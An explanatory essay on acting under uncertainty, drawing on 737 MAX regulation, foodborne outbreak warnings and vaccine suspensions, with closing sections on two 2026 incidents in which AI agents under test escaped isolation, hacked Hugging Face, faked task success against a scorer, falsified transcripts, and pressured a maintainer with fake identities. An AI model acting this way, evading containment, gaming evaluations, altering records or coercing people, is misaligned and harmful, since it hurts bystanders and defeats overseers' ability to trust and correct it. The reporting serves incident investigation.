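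On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. It is more likely that the FAA had badly underestimated the danger than that an event with a 1% chance had happened. By the time it was grounded, the MAX had suffered roughly two fatal crashes per million flights, according to unofficial industry estimates in *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted by ProgramBusiness. The previous 737 model had one per 10 million.

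### Would 99 crews out of 100 recover?

The prediction of 15.4 crashes depended on the assumption that 99 of 100 crews would respond correctly when MCAS failed. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA expected this response within ten seconds. In TARAM, this assumption is part of the conditional probability, which multiplies the other factors. If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the predicted number of crashes would be ten times as high.

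The first row of this table uses the FAA's assumption, and the other two are illustrations. All three use the 30-year fleet life and 387 airplanes.

| Crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Crashes expected from December 3, 2018, to the end of July 2019 | Deaths expected in that period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 10 in 100 | 154 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 50 in 100 | 770 | 1.4 | 260 |

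On the FAA's assumption, grounding nearly 400 new airliners for eight months would have been hard to justify on cost alone. If ten crews in 100 failed, the same grounding would have been expected to save about 50 lives, making the case for it much stronger.

Evidence already suggested that the assumption was too optimistic. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but has found no record of telling the FAA. The House committee thought the test showed that the 99% figure was probably a gross overestimate. The test does show that even an expert could respond too slowly, though one result can't establish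 how often crews would fail.

Airline pilots would also face several alarms at once. In September 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. The FAA acknowledged in written answers to the U.S. House that the industry's assumptions about response times had not accounted for the full range of pilot experience around the world.

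A simulator test with ordinary airline crews could have exposed a serious error fairly quickly. If one crew in ten fails, the chance that 30 crews in a row all succeed is only about 4%, so 30 successes would have been good evidence that the failure rate was below one in ten. Confirming the FAA's figure would have been much harder, because showing with similar confidence that no more than one crew in 100 fails would take about 300 successes in a row. Crews who expect a fault in a simulator also tend to do better than crews who are surprised by one in flight.

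Such a test also has to be independent of the manufacturer. The FAA later tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure before letting the MAX fly again, and the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### Acting too late and acting too weakly

An agency acts too late if people are hurt while it waits for evidence it did not need. This often happens because the agency demands too much certainty about the hazard. An agency can also act promptly but too weakly, leaving much of the danger in place, as the FAA did with its order of November 2018. Agencies that act too weakly may have overestimated how much harm their measure would prevent.

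The FAA defended its response, saying it had acted immediately and had already decided to require a redesign of MCAS when it issued the order. It said TARAM was one of several tools and helped it decide how quickly Boeing had to make the change. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told House staff that aircraft designers had always counted on pilots to intervene. Boeing said its own risk analysis agreed with the FAA's, FlightGlobal reported. The inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were consistent with its usual process, according to HSToday.

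Some of the FAA's other arguments are weaker. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that such analyses often overstate the risk to be safe, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. But the FAA tells engineers in its draft handbook not to overstate risk, because inflated estimates can divert its limited resources. Dickson also told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. He later wrote that the agency knew after the crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. That was enough for a hazard finding, which the FAA made when it issued its order.

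The House committee accused the FAA of gambling with the public's safety. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX airplanes between the two crashes, all with the same flaw. The committee could not establish which senior officials knew about the prediction of 15.4 crashes, and Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019, he and other FAA officials had told DeFazio the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". DeFazio later asked why the FAA had not grounded the airplane once it had the analysis, according to Aerospace America.

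DeFazio's criticism makes most sense as a complaint about how little the FAA did after December 3. By then the FAA knew that its order left a risk large enough to require a redesign, and that its estimate of that risk depended on how pilots would behave. Short of a grounding, it could have named MCAS in a revised order, required simulator training, or stopped deliveries until the fix was ready. All of these would have cost less than a grounding, though nobody knows whether they would have saved flight 302. Instead, the agency and Boeing signed a schedule for the redesign on February 13, less than four weeks before the crash.

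The FAA was also slow after the second crash. China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and others stopped MAX flights first. The FAA completed another risk analysis on March 12 and grounded the airplane on March 13, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage supported a link with the Lion Air crash. The inspector general found that officials had waited for better data and had not overruled staff who wanted to act sooner.

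The FAA had a reason to wait because it could expect useful data within days. But if the MAX had kept crashing at the same rate, there would have been about a 2% chance of a third crash in three more days with all 387 airplanes flying. The actual risk was lower because many were already grounded. But a brief grounding would have been easy to reverse if the satellite data had pointed to a different cause.

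## What happens when early advice turns out to be wrong?

When an agency warns about the wrong thing, people stay exposed to the real danger, and others bear the expense of a precaution that may protect nobody. In June 2008, US officials told the whole country to avoid certain tomatoes during a Salmonella outbreak that they later tied mainly to hot peppers. They withdrew the advice after 40 days. In May 2011, officials in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly E. coli outbreak. They withdrew the claim after five days, but German authorities needed another ten to confirm sprouts as the source.

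An agency can also do harm by acting on a hazard it has identified correctly, and this is the main worry when officials suspend a vaccine.

### Tomatoes, 2008

On May 22, 2008, New Mexico's health department told the CDC about four people with the same rare strain of Salmonella and 15 more whose strain laboratories had not yet identified. Investigators interviewed 19 patients in detail to list suspect foods. They then compared 51 patients with 106 healthy people from the same communities. The odds of having eaten raw tomatoes were 5.6 times as high among the patients, according to the CDC's *Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections Associated with Multiple Raw Produce Items* (2008).

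The evidence against tomatoes was reasonable. They had carried Salmonella before, and patients were not significantly more likely than healthy people to have eaten salsa or guacamole, which seemed to make the other ingredients in those dishes less likely sources. On June 3 the FDA, which regulates most US food, warned consumers in New Mexico and Texas. On June 7, with 145 known cases in 16 states, it extended the warning nationwide.

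But the investigators had not asked about jalapeño or serrano peppers, because only five of the first 19 patients remembered eating any pepper other than a bell pepper. Many patients had probably eaten jalapeños or serranos without knowing. *National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* (Mody, Greene and colleagues, 2011) describes three customers of a Texas restaurant chain who also took part in a national study. All three had eaten salsa containing raw jalapeños, but two told the national interviewers they had not eaten any.

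By mid-June, investigators had reason to doubt the tomato theory. The FDA could not trace the suspect tomatoes to a common farm or distributor. Many of the patients had also eaten Mexican-style food, which tomatoes did not easily explain because people eat them in almost every cuisine. On June 20, investigators began studying customers of a restaurant in Wichita Falls, Texas, where they could check the recipes instead of relying on customers to remember the ingredients.

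Of 47 patients there, 46 had eaten raw tomatoes and 45 had eaten raw jalapeños, usually in the same salsa. Comparing them with 40 healthy customers made it possible to separate the two ingredients, because 29 of the healthy customers had eaten raw tomatoes but only 16 had eaten raw jalapeños. When Mody and colleagues analyzed both ingredients together, the association between tomatoes and illness disappeared. The restaurant chain's salsa contained canned tomatoes, so raw jalapeños were the only ingredient the two salsas could have had in common.

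Officials were slow to change their public position. On July 1 an FDA representative still called tomatoes the "lead suspect", according to the Produce Safety Project's *Breakdown*, a review of the outbreak backed by the Pew Charitable Trusts. Two days later, Minnesota told both agencies that its own restaurant study pointed to jalapeños. The first nationwide warning about jalapeños came on July 9, and the FDA lifted the tomato warning on July 17. Laboratories eventually found the outbreak strain on peppers and in irrigation water from a Mexican farm, but never on a tomato.

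The final count was 1,500 confirmed cases, according to *2008 outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul infections associated with raw produce* (2011). About a fifth of the patients went to the hospital and two died. Tomato growers lost an estimated $100 million or more in Florida and nearly $14 million in Georgia.

More than 800 patients were already ill by June 7, most of them unknown to the CDC, so even a perfect warning that day would have come too late for more than half of all patients. About 600 more fell ill afterward. Some of them may have avoided tomatoes but kept eating peppers, though nobody has counted how many.

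The warning may also have been partly right. In August 2008 the CDC still thought tomatoes might have spread the infection early in the outbreak. In a survey of 75 Texans who fell ill before June 7, 85% remembered eating raw tomatoes and only 39% remembered raw jalapeños. This survey did ask about peppers, but its results depended on people knowing what was in their food.

### Cucumbers, 2011

German investigators made nearly the same mistake three years later. In May 2011, adults in northern Germany began arriving at hospitals with bloody diarrhea and a complication that can cause kidney failure. A team from the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, reached Hamburg on May 20 and interviewed 12 patients, three of whom remembered eating sprouts.

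The team left sprouts out of its first comparison of sick and healthy people. The Robert Koch Institute's *Final presentation and evaluation of epidemiological findings in the EHEC O104:H4 Outbreak* (2011) defends this as standard practice, because testing too many foods produces some false matches by chance. Investigators therefore test only foods that could explain a large share of the cases. But 12 interviews is a very small sample. Even if 40% of all patients would have remembered eating sprouts, there was almost a one in four chance that no more than three in a group of 12 would remember.

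Patients also had trouble remembering whether they had eaten sprouts, because people forget a garnish more easily than a salad. When investigators later went back to eight patients who had denied eating sprouts or were unsure, three said they definitely had.

The first study pointed to raw tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. On May 25, the institute and the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) advised people not to eat these vegetables raw, especially in northern Germany.

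Hamburg went further the next day. After its laboratory found a dangerous type of E. coli on Spanish cucumbers, the city announced that they were the source of the outbreak, DW's *E. coli outbreak* (2011) reported. But the laboratory had not yet established that the strain on the cucumbers matched the one in the patients. On May 31 Hamburg's health minister, Cornelia Prüfer-Storcks, acknowledged that the strains did not match and that the source was still unknown, according to Fruitnet.

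According to Just Food, Prüfer-Storcks argued that the cucumbers were a health hazard anyway. Bacteria like these can make people seriously ill, so Hamburg had good reason to remove the contaminated cucumbers from sale. Its mistake was to announce that they had caused the outbreak when a test that could settle the question was only days away.

The general advice about salad vegetables stayed in force, and new evidence seemed to confirm it. At a Frankfurt company with an outbreak in its two canteens, employees who had bought salad were about six times as likely to fall ill as those who had not. The BfR took this and another study as support for the original finding, but the canteens also served sprouts, so the result was consistent with either salad vegetables or sprouts being the source.

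The Robert Koch Institute linked the illness to sprouts after changing its method. It identified ten groups who had eaten at the same restaurant, asked each person which meal they had ordered, showed them photographs as a reminder, and got the ingredients from the chef. Of the 115 people whose meals contained sprouts, 31 fell ill, compared with none of the 37 others. Tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce showed no significant association with illness.

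Officials named sprouts as the suspected source on June 5, and laboratory tests confirmed it on June 10, according to *Prospective Genomic Characterization of the German Enterohemorrhagic Escherichia coli O104:H4 Outbreak*. Authorities then lifted the advice on the other vegetables. Investigators linked all 41 identified places of infection, including restaurants, to one sprout farm in Lower Saxony and traced the contamination to fenugreek seeds from Egypt.

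Germany recorded 3,842 cases and 53 deaths. New cases peaked on May 22, before either warning, so the wrong advice probably did not cause most of this harm. European farmers claimed losses of up to €417 million a week, Medical Xpress (2011) reported. The European Union paid vegetable producers €227 million in compensation, according to The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011).

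### Who pays for the mistake?

American growers who sued the government lost. Seaside Farm, a South Carolina tomato grower, sought about $15 million, arguing that the FDA had been negligent. The FDA had included South Carolina on its list of states with safe tomatoes, but news reports left the list out, and FDA officials did not mention it when discussing the outbreak. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because Congress lets the FDA use its own judgment about when to warn the public. Judge Wilkinson wrote in *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States* (2016) that acting too soon and waiting too long can both have serious consequences, and that courts should not second-guess the choice. Other growers argued that the FDA had in effect taken their property. Harvard Law School's *Seeing Red* (2016) explains that they lost because the agency had only given out information and had not banned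 any tomatoes.

German courts treated the two warnings of 2011 differently. A Berlin court rejected claims over the federal advice on tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce, partly because the agencies had explained how uncertain they were, according to the BfR. But a Hamburg court ruled in 2015 that the city should compensate Frunet, a Spanish cooperative whose cucumbers it had wrongly named as the likely source (Food Safety News, *German Court Spanish Cucumber Grower Should Be Compensated for Being Wrongly Accused*, 2015). About six years after the outbreak, Hamburg settled with Frunet and another Spanish company for a mid-six-figure sum each, much less than they first demanded.

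Legal protection of this kind makes it easier for an agency to warn early, which is valuable when people are dying, but it also means the agency does not bear the cost of a false alarm. Officials applying the expected-cost rule may therefore give too little weight to growers' losses. A compensation fund like the European one deals with this better than a lawsuit because it can pay growers without a court finding anyone at fault.

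### Two vaccine suspensions

In 1999 and 2021, US officials suspended vaccines after a handful of reports of a serious side effect, and both times the side effect was real.

| | Rotavirus vaccine, 1999 | Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side effect | Intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it | Blood clots, mostly in the brain, combined with a low platelet count |
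| Reports that prompted the suspension | 15, after about 1.5 million doses | 6, after about 6.8 million doses |
| What happened next | Suspended on July 16. The CDC's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation on October 22 | Paused on April 13. Officials lifted the pause on April 23 and added a warning |
| Later estimate of the risk | About 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants | About 3 per million doses |

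The 15 reports in 1999 were weak evidence by themselves. Some babies get intussusception without the vaccine, and the CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after that many doses. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, most of the reports followed the first dose, and sparse early data from Minnesota and northern California also suggested a higher risk. The CDC therefore asked doctors to postpone the vaccine until November while it collected better data.

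That data confirmed the danger. In *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (2001), Murphy and colleagues found that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high three to 14 days after the first dose.

The 2021 reports were fewer but more telling, because brain clots with low platelets are extremely rare and European regulators had just linked the same combination to a similar vaccine from AstraZeneca. The pause also gave officials time to tell doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make these patients worse. The CDC had confirmed 15 cases when the pause ended and 60 by March 2022, nine of them fatal. By then it had recommended other Covid-19 vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine's use.

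Both suspensions were aimed at the right hazard, so the dispute is about whether suspending did more harm than good. In the United States, rotavirus put many babies in the hospital but killed few, and parents could wait for a safer vaccine. In poorer countries it killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, and a vaccine risk of 1 in 10,000 would have been well worth taking. However, the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine, and replacements did not arrive until 2006. Poorer countries had no say in the decision, which may have been bad for them even though it was sensible for the United States.

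Little research has examined how the 1999 suspension affected public confidence. By the mid-2010s, more than 70% of American toddlers had completed a course of one of the newer rotavirus vaccines, so any distrust did not stop most parents from accepting them.

There is more evidence for 2021, but it is mixed. YouGov, a polling company, asked Americans about the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine before and after the pause was announced, and the share who considered it safe fell from 52% to 37%. KFF, a health research organization, asked unvaccinated people whether the news had changed their minds about getting a Covid-19 vaccine. About one in five said it had, some of them only about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The YouGov figures measure opinion of one brand, which ought to fall when people learn of a real side effect. The KFF figure comes closer to measuring lost confidence in Covid-19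 vaccines generally, but people are not very good at judging why they changed their minds, and some respondents may never have intended to get vaccinated.

Some critics blamed the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations for a decline in daily doses that began at about the same time. But that vaccine had made up less than 5% of the doses given by then, and by mid-April many of the people most eager to be vaccinated already had been. National totals cannot show whether the decline came from the pause or from having fewer eager people left to vaccinate. A better test would compare places that had relied heavily on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with similar places that had not.

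### Closing schools for four days

Officials can correct themselves quickly when they know in advance what would change their minds. In spring 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1, spread from Mexico to the United States, and early reports suggested it might kill many young people. On May 1 the CDC advised schools with a confirmed case to consider closing for up to two weeks, and hundreds closed.

On May 5 the CDC reversed its advice and told schools to stay open and parents to keep sick children at home. Most American cases had turned out to be mild, and the virus was already so widespread that closing individual schools would do little to contain it. The health secretary and the CDC's acting director announced the change at a press conference.

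The original advice was reasonable given what the CDC knew. It was also easy to reverse, since a closed school can reopen the next morning, while tomatoes left unsold for a month are lost. The CDC could change course without finding a different cause, because it only needed to learn that the illness was milder than it had feared, and each day's new cases helped to show this.

### Safeguards against four kinds of error

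An agency can limit the damage from naming the wrong target by stating how confident it is and which test is still to come. The CDC learned to do this during the 2008 outbreak. On June 27 it named tomatoes as the likely source on its website. By July 7 it listed tomatoes, hot peppers and cilantro as suspects and said it could not confirm or rule out any of them. On July 10 the CDC (2008) said the original tomato finding was based only on people in New Mexico and Texas who had fallen ill in May. If it had written this in early June, shops might still have pulled tomatoes, but consumers would have had some reason to be careful with salsa too.

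**Warning too broadly.** In 2008, the FDA tried to protect growers by listing the types of tomatoes, states and countries that it had cleared, but consumers stopped buying all kinds of tomatoes, and several large retailers removed them. The Produce Safety Project thought a map of the cleared areas would have been clearer than a list, and blamed part of the confusion on five agencies announcing the outbreak separately over four days. Exemptions seem to get lost when others repeat a warning, as the word "consider" did in the CDC's advice on vaping, so the agency issuing the warning probably needs to put them in the headline.

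**Advice can stay in force after the facts have changed.** Dating the data helps, and the CDC's update of June 30, 2008, gave its case count as of 9 p.m. the night before (CDC (2008)). But a recent date can make old information look current. It typically took 17 days from the start of a patient's illness for the laboratory result to reach the CDC's national database, which is why the agency knew of only 145 cases when more than 800 people were already ill. In 2011 the Robert Koch Institute dealt with this delay by "now-casting", which used past reporting delays to estimate how many patients were already in the hospital but not yet in the data. By June 23 its estimates showed that the outbreak was fading and that the low recent counts were not just due to late reports.

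An expiry date would force officials to decide whether the advice is still justified. The CDC did something similar in 1999 when it postponed the rotavirus vaccine until November. Suppose the FDA had set its national tomato warning to expire after 14 days. It would probably have renewed the warning on June 21, because the Texas study had only just begun. To renew it again on July 5, it would have had to explain why it was still singling out tomatoes after studies in two states had pointed to jalapeños. A sound warning could lapse because nobody gets around to renewing it, so an expiry date suits advice to the public better than an order to ground aircraft.

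When an agency withdraws a warning, it should try to reach everyone who heard the original. The 2009 press conference is a good model. There is little evidence on how well this works, and the agency can't control how much attention journalists give to a correction.

In both food outbreaks, investigators abandoned their first theory after using a method that did not depend on the original list of suspected foods. Restaurant recipes included the foods that patients had forgotten. Mody and colleagues also counted a dish as containing raw tomatoes if it normally did, even if the restaurant said it had stopped using them. This favored the tomato theory, but the theory still failed. The Hospitalist reported that researchers who studied the 2008 outbreak later concluded that investigators need to keep exploring other hypotheses while an outbreak is under way.

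It also helps to ask whether a new result would have looked different if the first theory were wrong. The Frankfurt salad study would have looked the same even if cucumbers were not the source, so it should not have made anyone more confident that they were. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, where a second calculation based on the same assumption about pilots would have given the agency no new information.

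### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty usually reduces trust only a little, depending on the wording, although officials often fear that people will ignore advice that sounds unsure. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues showed nearly 5,800 people statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without an indication of how uncertain they were. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced it more. The participants were not in danger, though, and did not have to act on the numbers.

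In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Petersen and colleagues had more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States read descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine. When the description disclosed drawbacks, fewer people wanted the vaccine, but trust in the health authorities rose. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. An agency that is open about drawbacks may therefore have to accept that some people will not follow its advice.

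*The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), by Batteux and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to an agency having to correct itself. In it, 328 British adults read a government announcement about how well a Covid-19 vaccine worked. Half read a confident version and half read one that acknowledged uncertainty. Everyone then received information that conflicted with the announcement. Trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the confident version. This small online study measured reactions within a single session, and nobody has tested whether the same happens over the weeks that a real warning lasts.

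## How quickly have investigators reached usable findings about AI incidents?

In two AI incidents in July 2026, the organizations involved had enough information to warn others within about a week of detecting the problem. Investigators took between six weeks and three months to explain why the AI models behaved as they did, and the explanation is still incomplete.

Both incidents involved agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, when they attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

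### Two tests that spilled into the real world

Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and copied private data. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the inquiry with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

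The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them connected with this attempt, and identifies no resulting harm. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

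| Stage | Hugging Face incident | AISI incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | July 8 to 13, with attacks on OpenAI's own systems until July 19 | July 25 to 28 |
| Detection | Hugging Face by July 13, OpenAI on July 19 | July 28 |
| Containment | Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13. OpenAI blocked the test on July 20 and shut down the last related model it had found on July 29 | July 28, within about an hour |
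| First public statement | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | August 4 |
| First outside findings | METR and Redwood Research, August 26 | Anthropic, October |
| Later revisions | OpenAI on July 28 and 29, then a technical report on August 26 | AISI, October 23 |

METR published its report 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and the NTSB published its urgent recommendations 41 days after the Washington collision. The AI inquiry was no faster by that measure, although METR did not get access until July 29.

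AISI published its first account a week after detecting the problem. It could move quickly because it had run the test itself and held the records, but this also meant it was investigating its own mistake. In August it said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, whose scope the two were still discussing. Anthropic's October assessment came from outside AISI, but Anthropic had built the model.

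### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had made a hazard finding earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the agents' improvised messaging to training runs in May. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using it and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it.

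The agents' activity caused an outage of a shared software service on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and reported a flaw to the vendor. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and within two days agents were getting out through a different flaw.

By July 5, OpenAI had good evidence that its tests could lead agents to take over systems they were not supposed to touch. It fixed the weaknesses the agents had used but kept running the tests that had led them to look for weaknesses. Like the FAA's first order on the 737 MAX, this response was prompt but too weak. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and said that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

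OpenAI then missed the main attack while it was happening. An alert on July 19 concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected it with the break-in Hugging Face had announced on July 16 only on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

### What the outside investigators could read

OpenAI decided what METR and Redwood could see. It set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and the parties agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits.

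The investigators relied mainly on transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Their findings changed as OpenAI gave them more records.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
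| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Too much doubt about the data to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity | A clearer account of the agents' reasoning, but important events might be missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% | A nearly complete sequence of events, and proof that agents had falsified some records |

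The investigators worked out how much was missing by checking one record against another. On the second visit, they drew a random sample of messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. On the last visit, they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the larger set. An outsider can run this check without trusting the company's assurance that it has handed over everything.

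On August 3, METR asked for broader data but offered to proceed without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI said the full set would take substantial time to assemble and chose to proceed without it, but later supplied most of it. If METR had published its August 7 draft, the public would have had its findings almost three weeks sooner but would not have learned that the agents had tampered with transcripts. That draft would probably have been enough for an urgent warning, since nobody disputed by then that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

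OpenAI also had the right to redact anything not already public, which it used to protect trade secrets, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that the report disclosed every redaction important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

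Some readers thought these terms too restrictive. On the web forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued against calling the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and withhold future access. The commenter wanted companies to grant "NTSB-level access", or legislators to require investigations of serious incidents. Another commenter objected that the investigators could not examine the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

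METR got broader terms from Anthropic, which had disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30. In one, a Claude model was supposed to target a fictional company but attacked a real website with the same name, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks, read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and speak to employees, who could share confidential information.

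### What they could not determine

METR's terms excluded several questions that an investigator would need to answer to prevent another attack: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them, which a safety recommendation would normally address.

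The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for information about the models' training. The company found that during one training run, models were sometimes rewarded after bypassing the intended method. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that one agent copied the answer it was supposed to work out and was rewarded for completing the task. This is a plausible partial cause of the incident, but an outsider would need the training records to check it. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticized the company's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning.

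Even within the scope of their work, the investigators could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They also could not rule out that agents had altered some records without leaving a trace, especially after July 13, when the agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

### The first account of the motive was wrong

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that they had done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make a faked success look genuine. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The test's designers estimate that about 30% to 40% of its target programs have this problem.

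The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers. They kept going because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

A developer who relied on the first account might have moved the solutions somewhere safer, which would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers. The hazard finding was usable on July 21 because keeping agents from reaching outside systems would have protected a developer whichever account of the motive was right.

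OpenAI corrected other details sooner. On July 28 it said that the "pre-release model" it had described was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and it disclosed that agents had also used four accounts on other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions are not a failure of public reporting as long as the organization dates them and explains what changed.

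### Better records than a crash leaves

Investigators of AI incidents often start with the kind of evidence that crash investigators can spend months or years trying to recover, as they did after the loss of Air France flight 447. Hugging Face began its analysis with a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. It used AI to read the log and did in hours what would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

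A test also produces many cases at once, including cases where nothing went wrong. AISI reviewed all 122 runs of its evaluation and found unsanctioned actions in ten. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Mythos 5 was more likely to take unsanctioned actions under these conditions, but the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left behind public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

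The records were harder to trust than a flight recorder, though, because agents could alter them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had made the record show something other than what happened. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, and more skillful tampering would have been harder to notice.

METR also had more records than anyone could read, and a single transcript could run to millions of words or word fragments. It therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarize them. The model once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time it reported differences between datasets that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so it sometimes described malicious actions too favorably. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but was not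 confident that its investigators would have noticed.

AI safeguards hindered both inquiries. Hugging Face first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, which refused because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. METR had a similar problem until OpenAI turned off the relevant filters.

### Replaying the AISI incident

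A chain of thought gives investigators unusually direct evidence of motive, but they still have to work out what the model believed about its situation. In August, AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it thought the people it contacted were part of a fictional exercise.

Investigators of AI incidents can test such questions by giving the same model the same task again with one detail changed, which crash investigators usually cannot do. AISI did this with its own incident and published the results on October 23 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In some replays, AISI told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, attacks should have become rarer, but they did not. When asked separately, the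 model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

These results count against the attack being an innocent misunderstanding, but they do not rule it out. The model may not have believed what AISI told it, since a fictional exercise can also include a statement that everything in it is real.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. Investigators can't tell from the attack rate alone whether these models are safer or may only behave better when a situation looks like a test. The MD-11's bearings would crack under the same loads whether or not they were being tested, so engineers could learn about them in a laboratory. To learn whether a newer model has fixed the problem, AI investigators first have to find out whether it detects that the replay is a test.

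Replays also take time and need a working model. AISI published its results 87 days after detecting the incident. METR could not replay the Hugging Face attack with the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a reasonable precaution against another attack, but it removed the investigators' best way to test a theory about the cause. OpenAI could have let them run the model on an isolated system to keep the risk low, but it had just learned that such a system is hard to build.

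### Who warned other developers?

Most of the early actions were precautions that the organizations took for themselves. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI blocked the test, cut its research systems' outside connections and later began watching its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely. AISI stopped all runs of the evaluation and restricted its own staff's access to the most capable models.

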